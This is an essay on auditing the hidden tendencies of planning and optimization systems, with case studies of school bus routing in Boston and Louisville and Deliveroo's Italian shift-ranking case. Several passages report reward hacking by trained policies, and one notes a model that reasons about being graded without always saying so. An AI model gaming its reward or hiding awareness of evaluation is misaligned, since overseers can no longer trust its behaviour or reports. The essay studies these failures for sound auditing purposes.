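# Do planning and optimization systems have dispositions worth auditing?

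## What optimizers are and what a disposition is

An optimizer is a computer system that chooses plans or actions by how they score on an objective. Companies and governments use optimizers to route buses and delivery vans, assign shifts, cool buildings, buy stock and set prices. The mathematics came to prominence during the Second World War. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes how planners in the United States and the Soviet Union looked for the best large-scale use of limited budgets at that time, in areas as different as wood production and the allocation of air forces.

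Most optimizers cannot hold a conversation, but someone who wants to know how one will behave can read its code and objective or watch what it does. Reading takes less work and is enough for simple systems. It is harder to determine whether some optimizers also have dispositions, which are stable tendencies that their owners neither wrote down nor expected, and whether anyone should look for them.

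"Optimizer" is a safer term for these systems than "agent," which many writers would use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that "agent" has no standard definition, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic stress different properties when they use it. "Optimizer" covers both one-line scoring formulas and neural networks, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a theory of agency.

### One depot, three vans

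Suppose a courier firm has one depot, three vans and a steady stream of parcels. The simplest way to automate its dispatching is a hand-written scoring rule. When a parcel comes in, the software scores each van by taking its distance from the pick-up address in kilometres and adding two for every parcel on board. The van with the lowest score gets the job. A van 3 km away with four parcels scores 11 and a van 8 km away with one parcel scores 10, so the farther van goes.

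Everything this rule does follows from one line of arithmetic, though it can have effects its author did not foresee. For example, a driver who serves tower blocks without lifts unloads slowly, keeps parcels on board longer and so gets fewer new ones, which lowers their pay if the firm pays by the parcel. But anyone who knows the town can work this out by thinking about the formula for ten minutes.

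A solver plans the whole day at once, searching for the best plan under an objective and constraints that people have written down. Laufer and colleagues describe what those people must supply. The decision variables are the choices open to the software, such as which van carries which parcel and the order of each van's stops. The objective might be to minimise total kilometres. A hard constraint must always be met (no van carries more than twenty parcels, no driver works more than eight hours). A soft constraint can be broken, but doing so adds a penalty to the score. If each delivery after six in the evening adds 5 to the kilometre total, the solver will deliver a parcel late whenever delivering it on time would take more than five extra kilometres. Setting the penalty at 5 is a value judgement about lateness and distance, whether or not the person who set it thought of it as one.

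The software then searches for a plan. A van with fourteen stops can make them in about 87 billion different orders, and three vans allow far more possible plans, so programmers rarely have the software try them all. Instead, they replace the problem with a similar but easier one, or use a method that looks for a good plan rather than the best one. Some of these methods guarantee that the plan's score is within a known factor of the best possible score. Without that guarantee, a firm can end up with a plan far from the best and not know it.

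So even a solver's specification, meaning everything that people wrote down for it, may not fully determine its behaviour. When several plans tie for the best score, the details of the search determine which one the drivers get. The specification also simplifies the world. In Laufer and colleagues' delivery example, the company assumes a fixed fuel consumption for each truck and leaves out speed and traffic lights. Slack, the spare time or capacity that lets a plan survive delays and errors, does not improve the score. If packing the tours tightly saves a few kilometres, they may take seven hours and fifty-eight minutes every day.

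The third approach is reinforcement learning, in which nobody writes the rule at all. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents it as a framework for making decisions in sequence under uncertainty. A state is the situation at one moment: where the vans are, which parcels are waiting, what time it is. An action is a choice open in that state, such as sending the second van to the station. A reward is a number that follows, perhaps plus 1 for a parcel delivered on time and minus 0.1 for every kilometre. A policy, written π, is the rule that leads from states to actions. If a run of the policy earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is

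r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of the policy, J(π), is its average return, and training consists of a great many small changes that tend to push J upward.

A half-trained policy would disrupt real deliveries, so the firm would normally train it in a simulator, a program that imitates the town. The finished policy is usually a neural network, stored as numbers that no one can read the way they can read the scoring rule. Its behaviour depends on the reward, the days included in the simulator and the point at which training stopped. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that training often produces a policy that is not the best one for its reward, and that better training can change behaviour abruptly. They cite a simulated running figure that began cartwheeling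 and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

### A glass before it breaks

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with this example because it is odd that two objects can differ only in what they would do. McKitrick's *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999) distinguishes the disposition (fragility) from its manifestation (shattering) and from the circumstance that sets it off (striking). A simpler word for that circumstance is "trigger."

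The tight delivery tours have the same structure. The trigger is a delay of more than two minutes, and the manifestation is a van that runs out of working hours with parcels still on board. The plan is just as fragile on a day without delays, but its owner sees only the low mileage.

David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the obvious definition of a disposition simple "but false". On that definition, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way were the trigger to occur. The definition can fail when the trigger itself changes the object. Suppose a dead electrical wire is connected to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is dead until the device acts. Similarly, when an optimizer goes on learning while in use, test inputs may produce the very tendency that they seem to reveal.

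A second, more practical complication is that something outside an object can prevent the behavior we would otherwise expect from it. A glass packed in foam doesn't break when struck. Many philosophers hold that the glass is still fragile and that the foam merely masks its fragility. Others reply that it has lost the disposition to break when struck and has kept only the disposition to break when struck without foam. A courier firm doesn't need to settle that dispute, but it does need to know whether something outside its solver is preventing harm. For example, if an experienced dispatcher adds ten minutes to every tour by hand, the solver's tight planning does no harm until the dispatcher goes on holiday.

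A disposition differs from a capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but lets gender or age influence its assignments. It can find the best allocation, and does so when those factors are absent, so a measure of its ability would miss the problem. When evaluators measure such a tendency as a rate, they usually call it a propensity, meaning how often a system does something it is able to do.

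A disposition also differs from a single error. One undelivered parcel may be the result of a bad address. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats a disposition as something an evaluator infers from patterns across many contexts and disturbances, and never observes directly. If the parcels for one housing estate stay in the van on 70 of 100 simulated days with a morning delay, and on 2 of 100 without one, the firm has found a propensity and most of what triggers it. Character is a broader term for dispositions that are consistent with one another and hold across different kinds of situation. Philosophers disagree over whether a machine can have character.

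### How people examine chatbots

Most recent work on the propensities of machines concerns language models. The simplest way to measure these propensities is a multiple-choice question. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 such questions covering 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and agreeableness. Each question offers one action that follows the stated objective, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason. A language model rated the questions without seeing the levels they were built for. Both ends of the range it gave matched the intended range on 30.5 percent of questions and came within one step on 83.2 percent. The battery is new, and this exercise checked only the questions, not the propensities of any AI system.

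The scoring model behind these items brings out how a propensity differs from an ability. With an ability θ, more is better, and the chance of success on a task of difficulty b rises along one S-shaped curve, σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and a sets the steepness. With a propensity, too much and too little can both do harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves,

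P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

which gives a hill between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. They illustrate the limits with a system that prefers red to blue and has to pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, the faintest liking for red spoils the choice. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong liking does. The size of the stake at which the choice flips measures the strength of the bias, and that idea needs no language at all.

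Besides asking fixed questions, evaluators can stage conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a tool for this called Petri in October 2025. One language model acts out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for behaviors such as deception and flattery. Evaluators can also read the text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit flaws in their reward functions often write in this text that they are doing so. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that "what would you do" questions have little to do with consequential situations, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded but does not always put this into words.

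An evaluator of a route planner has none of this. The planner takes in addresses and outputs routes. A solver may keep a log of its search, but the log lists the plans it tried and their scores, and contains no statement of purpose that could be honest or dishonest. The evaluator therefore has only the written specification and the planner's behaviour to work from.

### When the score and the purpose part

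The people responsible for an optimizer have a true objective, which is what they want from it. They can seldom write it down in full, so they give the system a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The courier firm wants customers to get their parcels, and its proxy is the number of parcels delivered on time. A policy trained on that proxy may learn to leave late parcels in the van for good, because delivering them would earn no reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that serves the true objective badly.

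Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the risk. A proxy J₁ and a true objective J₂ are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). This means that some change of policy raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally but not the kitchen, no such pair of policies exists. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. Hackability can also depend on small differences in the true values. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is not hackable when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but it is when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the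 other two together.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose partly at random, the only safe pairs of objectives are trivial ones, in which both rank all policies alike or one is constant. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) concludes from this that every non-trivial proxy has exploits. This slightly overstates the result, because Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial safe pairs exist for any finite set of policies, and a solver with forty parcels and three vans chooses from a very large but finite set of plans. But a proxy can fail even when the set is small, as it can for the robot, which has only eight ways to clean three rooms.

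The definition is also strict in that a single bad pair is enough to meet it, whether or not training would ever lead there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from how people choose a proxy. A designer has ordinary behaviour in mind, which they call the base policy, and picks a quantity that correlates with the true objective under that behaviour. Human dispatchers deliver late parcels anyway, so under human dispatching the on-time count is a fair guide to whether customers are content. Optimization then moves the system into behaviour that no dispatcher showed, and the correlation fails. On their definition, reward hacking has occurred when the optimized policy does worse on the true objective than the base policy did. This gives an auditor a usable threshold, since a merely mediocre result does not count, and lets them compare the system's results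 with those from before the optimizer was introduced.

### Studying machines as one studies animals

If neither a system's objective nor an interview reveals how it behaves, the remaining options are observation and experiment. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a science of studying machines this way. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, got the idea through his friendship with the animal behaviourist Iain Couzin. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2019), he recalled asking himself why Couzin was not studying online bots. Couzin became one of his 22 co-authors, who came from biology, economics, psychology and other fields.

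They use "AI agents" for both complex and simple algorithms, and their open questions include how aggressively a driverless car overtakes and whether competitors' pricing algorithms collude. They give two reasons to watch such systems. Firms keep most of the code secret, so outsiders see only inputs and outputs. And even someone who has the code may be unable to predict the output, because the mathematics is too long to follow or because the environment changes, sometimes in response to the algorithm.

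Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, posed four questions that can also be asked about an optimizer. If a delivery policy strands late parcels, the first question is about mechanism, or what in the state triggers the behaviour. The second is about development, which an investigator would study by looking at the reward and the simulated days on which the policy trained. The third is about function, or what the behaviour does for somebody that keeps it in use. Perhaps the firm's largest client likes the on-time figures. The fourth is about evolution, for instance which older software the firm adapted. An investigator can compare one machine's behaviour under different conditions to find what stays constant, or compare several machines under the same condition.

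Rahwan and colleagues anticipate the objection that this approach treats software as a creature. They reply that studying how dogs behave is useful even though a dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone. They also warn against excessive anthropomorphism and note that engineers can take a program apart far more thoroughly than a biologist can an animal. However, their paper is a research agenda, and most of its examples are questions. It makes a good argument that knowing a program's code may not be enough to predict its behaviour, but leaves open how often this is true of simpler optimizers.

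### Which dispositions are worth an audit

A behavioural audit is an examination of what a system does across chosen conditions, as distinct from a reading of its code or objective. It costs time, and every system has endless tendencies that would not repay it. A disposition is worth auditing if it meets four conditions:

1. It cannot be read off the specification. A competent person who has the written objective, constraints or reward, but has not run the system, would not predict it.
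2. It is stable enough to predict, so that the same trigger brings the same response next week.
3. It matters to someone, such as a customer, a driver or the firm.
4. Someone can change it or guard against it.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, and it can be met to different degrees. In one sense the code and inputs determine everything a program does, but this doesn't help the owner if nobody can work out the consequences in practice. The scoring rule's bias against slow unloaders fails the condition because reading the formula is the right way to find it, although the bias matters to the drivers and is easy to fix. The stranded late parcels are a borderline case because they are easy to overlook but obvious once someone points them out. A trained policy that avoids one housing estate after a morning delay, for reasons hidden in its simulated training, clearly meets the condition.

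On a rival view, saying that optimizers have dispositions is either trivial or misleading. Salt is disposed to dissolve, and a thermostat is disposed to switch on the heating. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, reports that some philosophers take all properties to be dispositions, or at least to bestow them, since even mass and charge appear to be dispositional. If so, every optimizer has dispositions, and saying so is uninformative. Engineers already use verification for what matters, stating what the system must do and checking that it does it. On this view, talk of dispositions adds only a suggestion of psychology and draws attention away from the people who wrote the specification.

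The point about triviality is sound, which is why the four conditions are for identifying dispositions worth finding, not for establishing that a system has any. Verification checks a system against its specification, and both the tight tours and the stranded parcels fully satisfy theirs. Once somebody has noticed the tendency, the best repair is usually to change the specification, by requiring ten minutes of slack or penalizing every parcel still in a van at night, and then verify again. But somebody has to notice the tendency first. Engineers could notice some tendencies by thinking harder about what they wrote, while others may only show up when the system runs, so the question has to be settled separately for each optimizer.

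## School bus routing in Boston and Louisville

School bus routing is a good first case because people wrote the solvers' objectives and Boston and Louisville left a long public record of the results. Boston used a solver to cut its bus fleet, then abandoned a timetable that an extension of the same method had produced. In Louisville, routes from another solver failed on the first day of the school year.

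### Boston's buses

Boston's public schools spent $120 million in 2016 transporting nearly 30,000 students to about 230 schools on 650 buses, as Professor Goodman recounts in an essay for The Regulatory Review. Staff drew the routes by hand. The district held a public competition for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won.

The team's method, which Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe in full, has four steps. The software first gives each child a stop within walking range by minimising

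number of stops + λ × total walking distance,

where λ is a weight that people choose. With a large λ every child gets the nearest stop. As λ shrinks, children walk farther so that buses can stop less often.

The second step joins the stops of a single school into trips. The software generates many possible trips, leaves out any that would keep a child on board too long, and picks a set that covers every stop while limiting both the number of trips and the time children spend riding. It keeps several sets for each school, some with few buses and long rides, others with more buses and shorter rides. In the third step, it picks one set per school, taking the whole city into account, and in the fourth it links trips to different schools into a daily schedule for each bus. A short trip frees the bus to serve another school, so the routes that use the fewest buses for one school can require more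 buses across the city. In experiments, giving the software two sets per school, instead of only the best one, improved its results by 20 percent.

The solver's plan for Boston needed 530 buses. The district wanted a smooth transition and took only 50 off the road in the first year, so it still ran about 70 more than the plan required. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports a 7 percent reduction in the fleet. The cut saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

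Bertsimas and colleagues also added slack by hand. Their solver uses a fixed travel time for each journey, so it cannot account for traffic jams. They therefore required buses to reach school 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, although unloading may take only three. They write that this makes children less likely to be late and a delay less likely to spread to the bus's next trip.

### The timetable that Boston dropped

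A bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times. In 1990, Boston assigned each of its schools an opening time of 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years, but the city never enforced the rule. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, which is hard on teenagers because their body clocks run late. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to open later than those in poorer ones.

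The MIT team extended its method to choose opening times as well. For every pair of schools and every pair of possible opening times, the software computes a penalty, which is high if one bus could not easily serve the first school's trips and then the second's. Policymakers can add other penalties, for instance for any high school that opens before 8:00. A timetable's score is the average of these penalties, weighted by the policymakers' priorities. The software picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until the score stops improving. One school's opening time can depend on the location of a school across town, because the two might share buses. With new opening times as well as new routes, the solver found a plan that needed only 450 buses.

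Boston wanted its new timetable to improve school hours as well as save money. The proposal would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. The School Committee approved the reform unanimously in December 2017. Two weeks later the district shelved it, after what UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, describes as intense complaints from parents, community groups and city councillors. Goodman adds that the opponents included representatives of the disadvantaged groups that the designers had set out to help. The plan would have changed the hours of 85 percent of schools, with a median change of one hour, and families had arranged jobs and childcare around the old hours.

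The cause was in the objective, which had no penalty for the change itself when a school's hours moved by two hours. School administrators had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal but chose to prioritize other goals. Anyone who noticed the omission could have predicted a large upheaval, and the district had the proposed hours for every school before the vote. Careful reading could therefore have found this side effect, as with the courier firm's bias against slow unloaders.

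It is also easy to fix in theory. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) assigns each school a penalty equal to the number of minutes between its old and new start times. But someone then has to decide how many extra buses to run to avoid an hour of disruption. Goodman criticizes Boston for asking people about their values in general while giving them almost no chance to see or adjust such trade-offs in the model.

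Two members of the Boston team later worked on school schedules in San Francisco, where schools had as many as 18 different start times and a new state law required later ones for teenagers. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) reports that all 133 schools there changed their hours in 2021. The researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, so the software could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials selected constraints in a spreadsheet and reviewed the resulting timetables. Delarue told UVA Darden that the aim was "good enough" schedules instead of the best ones. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), the new hours save more than $5 million a year, and most of the elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved of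 them.

San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. It faced a legal deadline, and its students were learning online when officials chose the new hours, so the change disrupted fewer routines. Still, its officials could find out what they would have to give up to meet a goal, or what would happen if they left it out, while they could still change their minds.

### August 9, 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, has about 93,000 students and was short of bus drivers. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes, and its staff expected to begin the next one with about 550 drivers. Internal estimates showed that a new school choice plan would require another 100 to 125 routes, because current students could keep their old school assignments while new students followed new boundaries. The district hired a company called AlphaRoute to redesign school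 opening times and bus routes. AlphaRoute's plan, delivered in July 2023, used 567 buses, 22 percent below the previous year's number of routes.

The fullest account of what followed is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an independent audit the district commissioned and received in 2024. On the first day of school, 68 percent of the morning arrivals that GPS recorded came after the bell. The share rose from 45 percent at schools opening at 7:40 to 74 percent at 8:40 and 82 percent at 9:40. In the afternoon, 57 percent of buses reached their schools after dismissal, and 16 percent were more than 45 minutes late. One principal reported that 40 children had to get off half a mile from their daycare centre. Some of the recorded late arrivals are probably false, because staff had not set the GPS boundaries around schools properly,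 but Prismatic thinks it unlikely that all of them are.

Some of this was first-day confusion. Drivers had route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of the usual 12 or so, and some drove in unfamiliar areas. But in a survey that December, only 3 percent of principals in the middle group of opening times and none in the latest group said their last morning bus arrived by the bell, compared with 56 percent in the earliest group. When Prismatic visited schools in January, it found late buses in all three groups, though it watched only four schools in each.

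### Thirty seconds per stop

AlphaRoute had asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of objectives and limits. Later, it wrote its own notes beside the answers.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time allowed per student boarding | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Morning arrival before the bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
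| Afternoon arrival before dismissal | 15–20 minutes, ideally | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes "used to be target" | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

(Magnet schools are specialised schools that draw students from the whole district.) Prismatic Services points out that the question marks probably mean the person answering did not know the current figures, so AlphaRoute was not replacing firm measurements. AlphaRoute also lowered the number of older students per bus, which made it harder to use fewer buses. The changes in the table all made it easier, and Prismatic judges that they probably made the routes harder to complete as planned.

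On a run with 15 stops and 50 students, the district's figures have the bus spending 15 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,400 seconds at its stops, or 23 minutes 20 seconds. AlphaRoute's figures give 15 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 700 seconds, or 11 minutes 40 seconds. If the district's figures are right, a bus on AlphaRoute's schedule falls 11 minutes 40 seconds behind on each run, or 35 minutes over three runs, less any gaps in the schedule. The average morning run in Louisville was smaller. The audit's counts suggest about a dozen stops and 34 riders, which would still put a bus nearly nine minutes behind on each run. Timing the stops for a few mornings could have shown which figures were closer to the truth.

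### An exception that became the rule

The earlier routing plan let buses arrive up to 55 minutes before the morning bell or 55 minutes after dismissal. The new plan lowered the limit to 40 minutes. Some district staff told Prismatic they believed they had made clear to AlphaRoute that 40 minutes was for exceptional cases. But AlphaRoute's January 2023 draft listed it as generally acceptable, and the final schedule applied it widely.

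The allowance makes a large difference to a solver that minimises buses. Suppose one bus serves schools that open at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40. If it has to reach each school 15 to 20 minutes early, its first arrival can be no earlier than 7:20 and its last no later than 9:25, which leaves at most 125 minutes for the second and third runs. If it can arrive anywhere from 40 to 5 minutes early, the first arrival can be at 7:00 and the last at 9:35, which leaves 155 minutes. The extra half hour lets one bus cover longer runs or an additional school, but children may have to wait up to 40 minutes for school to open, instead of 20.

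A human dispatcher who hears "up to 40 minutes, if you must" will use the allowance sparingly, but for a solver, the exception has to be written in numbers. The district and AlphaRoute could have set a penalty for every run that came more than 20 minutes early, or a cap on the share of such runs. With 40 minutes entered as an ordinary limit, a plan that uses it on every run scores no worse than one that never does.

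The plan also had a feature that Prismatic calls unusual. In about a quarter of cases (374 of 1,491), a bus had to reach two or more schools that opened at the same time in the morning. Bus 1332 took children to three schools that all opened at 7:40, and Prismatic's observers saw it leaving the first at 6:50. In the afternoon such a bus cannot be at its second school when classes end, so staff there have to stay and supervise. The audit does not report that anyone asked for this arrangement. It probably arose because the allowance permitted it and it helped keep the number of buses down. A person reading the spreadsheet could easily have missed it.

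### Why spare minutes disappear

Any bus schedule can run short of spare time as Louisville's did if the solver minimises buses and has no requirement or reward for slack. Such a solver will use up spare time wherever doing so saves a bus. Requiring less slack can only lower the minimum number of buses needed to serve every school or leave it unchanged, because a plan that leaves ten spare minutes in every run also meets a requirement of five. Spare minutes that cannot save a bus may stay in the plan, but they fall wherever the search happens to leave them, which may not be on the runs with the worst traffic.

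On the road, spare minutes matter a great deal. If every run takes d minutes longer than planned, and the plan leaves g spare minutes between runs, then the bus's delay at the end of run k is

Dₖ = max(0, Dₖ₋₁ − g) + d,

starting from D₀ = 0. With d at 11 minutes 40 seconds and no gaps, the delays are 11:40, 23:20 and 35:00. A bus scheduled to arrive five minutes before each bell then misses the three bells by 6:40, 18:20 and 30:00. With ten spare minutes between runs the delays are 11:40, 13:20 and 15:00, and a bus scheduled to arrive 15 minutes early is on time for all three. The rising share of late buses on August 9 fits this pattern, although missing stops and unfamiliar roads would also have caused delays that built up through the morning.

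Drivers in Louisville were used to two runs each morning and two each afternoon, or three if they also served an early childhood school. Under the new schedule, 382 of 554 buses had three or more in the morning, and 324 of 564 had four or five in the afternoon. A bus count also leaves out distance, and the buses' mileage rose by 45 percent between December 2022 and December 2023. Prismatic Services suspects this was mainly because most buses now drove different routes in the afternoon than in the morning, and because the district made less use of depots where children change buses. AlphaRoute had expected the separate afternoon routes to save 10 percent of buses.

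Human planners also remove slack when drivers are scarce. The 55-minute allowance dates from before AlphaRoute's plan, and in early 2022 the district already had more than 300 cases of a bus going out twice for schools on the same schedule. But planners working by hand cannot search millions of combinations, and they probably leave spare time in a plan without meaning to. A solver finds much of that time. People who put slack back, as the Boston team did, have to decide how much they want and write it down.

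Louisville's buses also had spare seats that the solver could not use, because the district planned a seat for every student entitled to one. That was about 62,700 children, while drivers counted around 51,100 riders on December mornings. Some families may have given up on the buses by then. Even so, reliable figures on who rode would have let planners fill the buses better and allow more time for the routes.

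### Later mornings for teenagers

Louisville's leaders had promoted the new hours partly as a way to let teenagers sleep. Their primary objective in the spreadsheet was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and their examples were later hours for middle and high schools, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note beside it began with "reduce bus count". It then listed moving middle and high schools to after 8:00, except magnet schools, which would start in either the earliest or the latest group, and did not mention crowding or ride length.

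In the schedule that the school board approved, 10 high schools and 12 middle schools kept their 7:40 start. Sixteen others moved to 8:40, and one high school and one middle school moved to 9:40. Prismatic could not tell whether AlphaRoute had tried to put all secondary schools later and then moved some back, or had never given the goal top priority. Prismatic did find possible swaps by looking at maps. For example, Atherton High School opened at 7:40 and used 23 morning buses, while two nearby elementary schools opened at 9:40 and together also used 23. This suggests that a later start for Atherton might have required few extra buses, but only another run of the solver could show whether the swap would have required more buses elsewhere.

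In Boston, the score counted later starts for teenagers among its goals, and the same kind of optimization gave nearly all high school students start times after 8:00. The difference between the cities is therefore weak evidence about solvers in general. If later starts carry no weight, or less weight than a bus, a solver will give them up whenever that saves a bus.

### AlphaRoute's reply

AlphaRoute rejects much of the audit in a 16-page response to the school board. Louisville's public broadcaster covered the response in *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (LPM News, 2024). The dispute has three main parts.

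One dispute is over how many students the July plan left without stops. Prismatic found that the plan had overlooked two schools almost entirely and left about 1,500 students without stops. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told LPM News that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He blames district staff for adding about 5,000 stops without allowing time for them. Prismatic says the added stops repaired AlphaRoute's omissions, and its estimates of the repairs total 5,018. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Prismatic knew the total when it made the estimates, and neither side could say exactly why staff had added each stop. AlphaRoute is right that unplanned stops make buses late, but 2,500 extra morning stops, spread evenly, would add only four to five stops per bus. At 60 seconds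 each, that is about four to five minutes, not counting detours or extra boarding.

The two companies also disagree about dates. Hanlon says that AlphaRoute delivered its intended final plan in May, and that the district then asked for another and didn't supply the data until mid-June. According to LPM News, Tatia Prieto, Prismatic's founder and lead auditor, says the May files were incomplete and were for checking stop locations.

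Hanlon's most serious charge is that Prismatic is a competitor with an interest in making AlphaRoute look bad. Prieto answered that her firm "sells neither algorithms nor routing software", won the audit in open bidding, and disclosed in its bid that it had helped a Maryland district rework its routes. The charge has some substance, since Prismatic does advise districts on routing, the audit uses that Maryland district as a good example, and several board members wanted Prismatic to help with Louisville's next routes. Its judgements of AlphaRoute's competence therefore call for some caution. The spreadsheet entries and GPS records are firmer evidence, and neither of LPM News's accounts mentions a challenge to the boarding times.

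### Who was responsible, and would a test have helped?

Very little of Louisville's trouble came from the solver alone. Some routes sent buses across the river into Indiana and back, which looks like a plain error in the software or its data. Schedules tended to be tight because the goal was to minimise the number of buses, and any competent solver would have done the same. The amount of damage this caused depended on the settings for boarding times, the five-minute margin and the unrestricted 40-minute allowance.

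Managers made decisions that no setting in the routing software could have fixed. They introduced new school choices, new hours and new routes on the same day, and kept their own transport department out of most of the planning. They hired AlphaRoute without checking references, although Cincinnati and Columbus had already had trouble with its plans. They were also short of drivers, and every spare minute added to the schedule would have required driving time they did not have.

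Louisville is a strong example for the view that checking the specification is enough. The halved boarding times and the missing penalty were visible in a spreadsheet, and an experienced dispatcher could have objected to them without running anything or talking about dispositions. It would have been much harder to work out from the spreadsheet that a quarter of the morning's assignments would send one bus to several schools with the same start time, or which schools would suffer most. The district could have found those facts in the finished plan before any child boarded a bus.

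School and district staff did check the bus schedule beforehand, and they found many problems. In late July, principals saw that some buses were scheduled to arrive late. Staff at one school pointed out that buses would come more than an hour after dismissal, and central office told them, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school". Several days before August 9, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

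Staff could also have run a stress test, using little more than the formula for delays above, by replaying the plan with 60 seconds per stop and 10 per student and counting the missed bells. In a paired test, they could have run the solver once with a five-minute margin and once with fifteen, keeping everything else the same, to see how many more buses the extra ten minutes would require. The district needed that number early in 2023, while it could still change the opening times or delay part of the reform. Instead, AlphaRoute's January update gave it proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road. AlphaRoute mentioned longer walks and rides in the update but did not say how many children they would affect. The school board approved the new hours on March 28, about six weeks before AlphaRoute delivered its first routes.

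## Deliveroo's shift-ranking algorithm before an Italian court

Deliveroo riders in Italy had only a general description of the software that ranked them, whereas school officials in Louisville could read the settings behind their bus routes in a spreadsheet. When three trade unions challenged the software in court, Deliveroo did not disclose the calculation. The court could still work out what the ranking would do to a rider who went on strike, and it ruled against Deliveroo on that basis.

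Commentators usually call the software "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a different program, which assigned orders to riders and played no part in ranking them. The ruling concerns the shift-booking system, which Deliveroo called self-service booking. As far as the judge could establish, it scored riders on two factors.

### How riders got their shifts

An order of the Bologna court, dated 31 December 2020, describes how Deliveroo riders booked sessions (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the following week's calendar to the 15 percent of riders with the best statistics at 11:00, to the next 25 percent at 15:00 and to the rest at 17:00. Later groups could choose only from the sessions that earlier groups had left.

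A rider's place in the ranking depended on two indices, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and neither cancelled it nor logged in within its first 15 minutes. The app checked riders' locations, and they could log in only from inside the zone they had booked. Participation was the number of times a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food. Deliveroo calculated both indices over the rider's last 14 days worked.

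Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, said he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third, where he sometimes got nothing. These figures are one man's experience, but Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, agreed that the first group had more choice. Riders could also log in without booking if a session had room, though Prisco had never managed to do so.

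### Why the court found discrimination

The unions were the Bologna branches of Filt, which organises transport workers, Filcams, which organises catering and service workers, and Nidil, which organises workers in non-standard jobs. All three belong to the CGIL confederation. They sued in December 2019 on behalf of riders in general and did not name any rider who had lost shifts by striking.

The judge, Chiara Zompì, found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Following Italy's supreme court, she counted trade union activity among the "personal beliefs" that the law protects. Striking during a booked session lowers a rider's reliability, and on a weekend evening it can lower participation too. The rider may then have to book later, when fewer sessions are available. Missing a session for a trivial reason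 has the same effect, and Zompì held that treating such different situations alike is typical of indirect discrimination. She applied the same reasoning to riders who are ill or disabled, or who have to look after a sick child.

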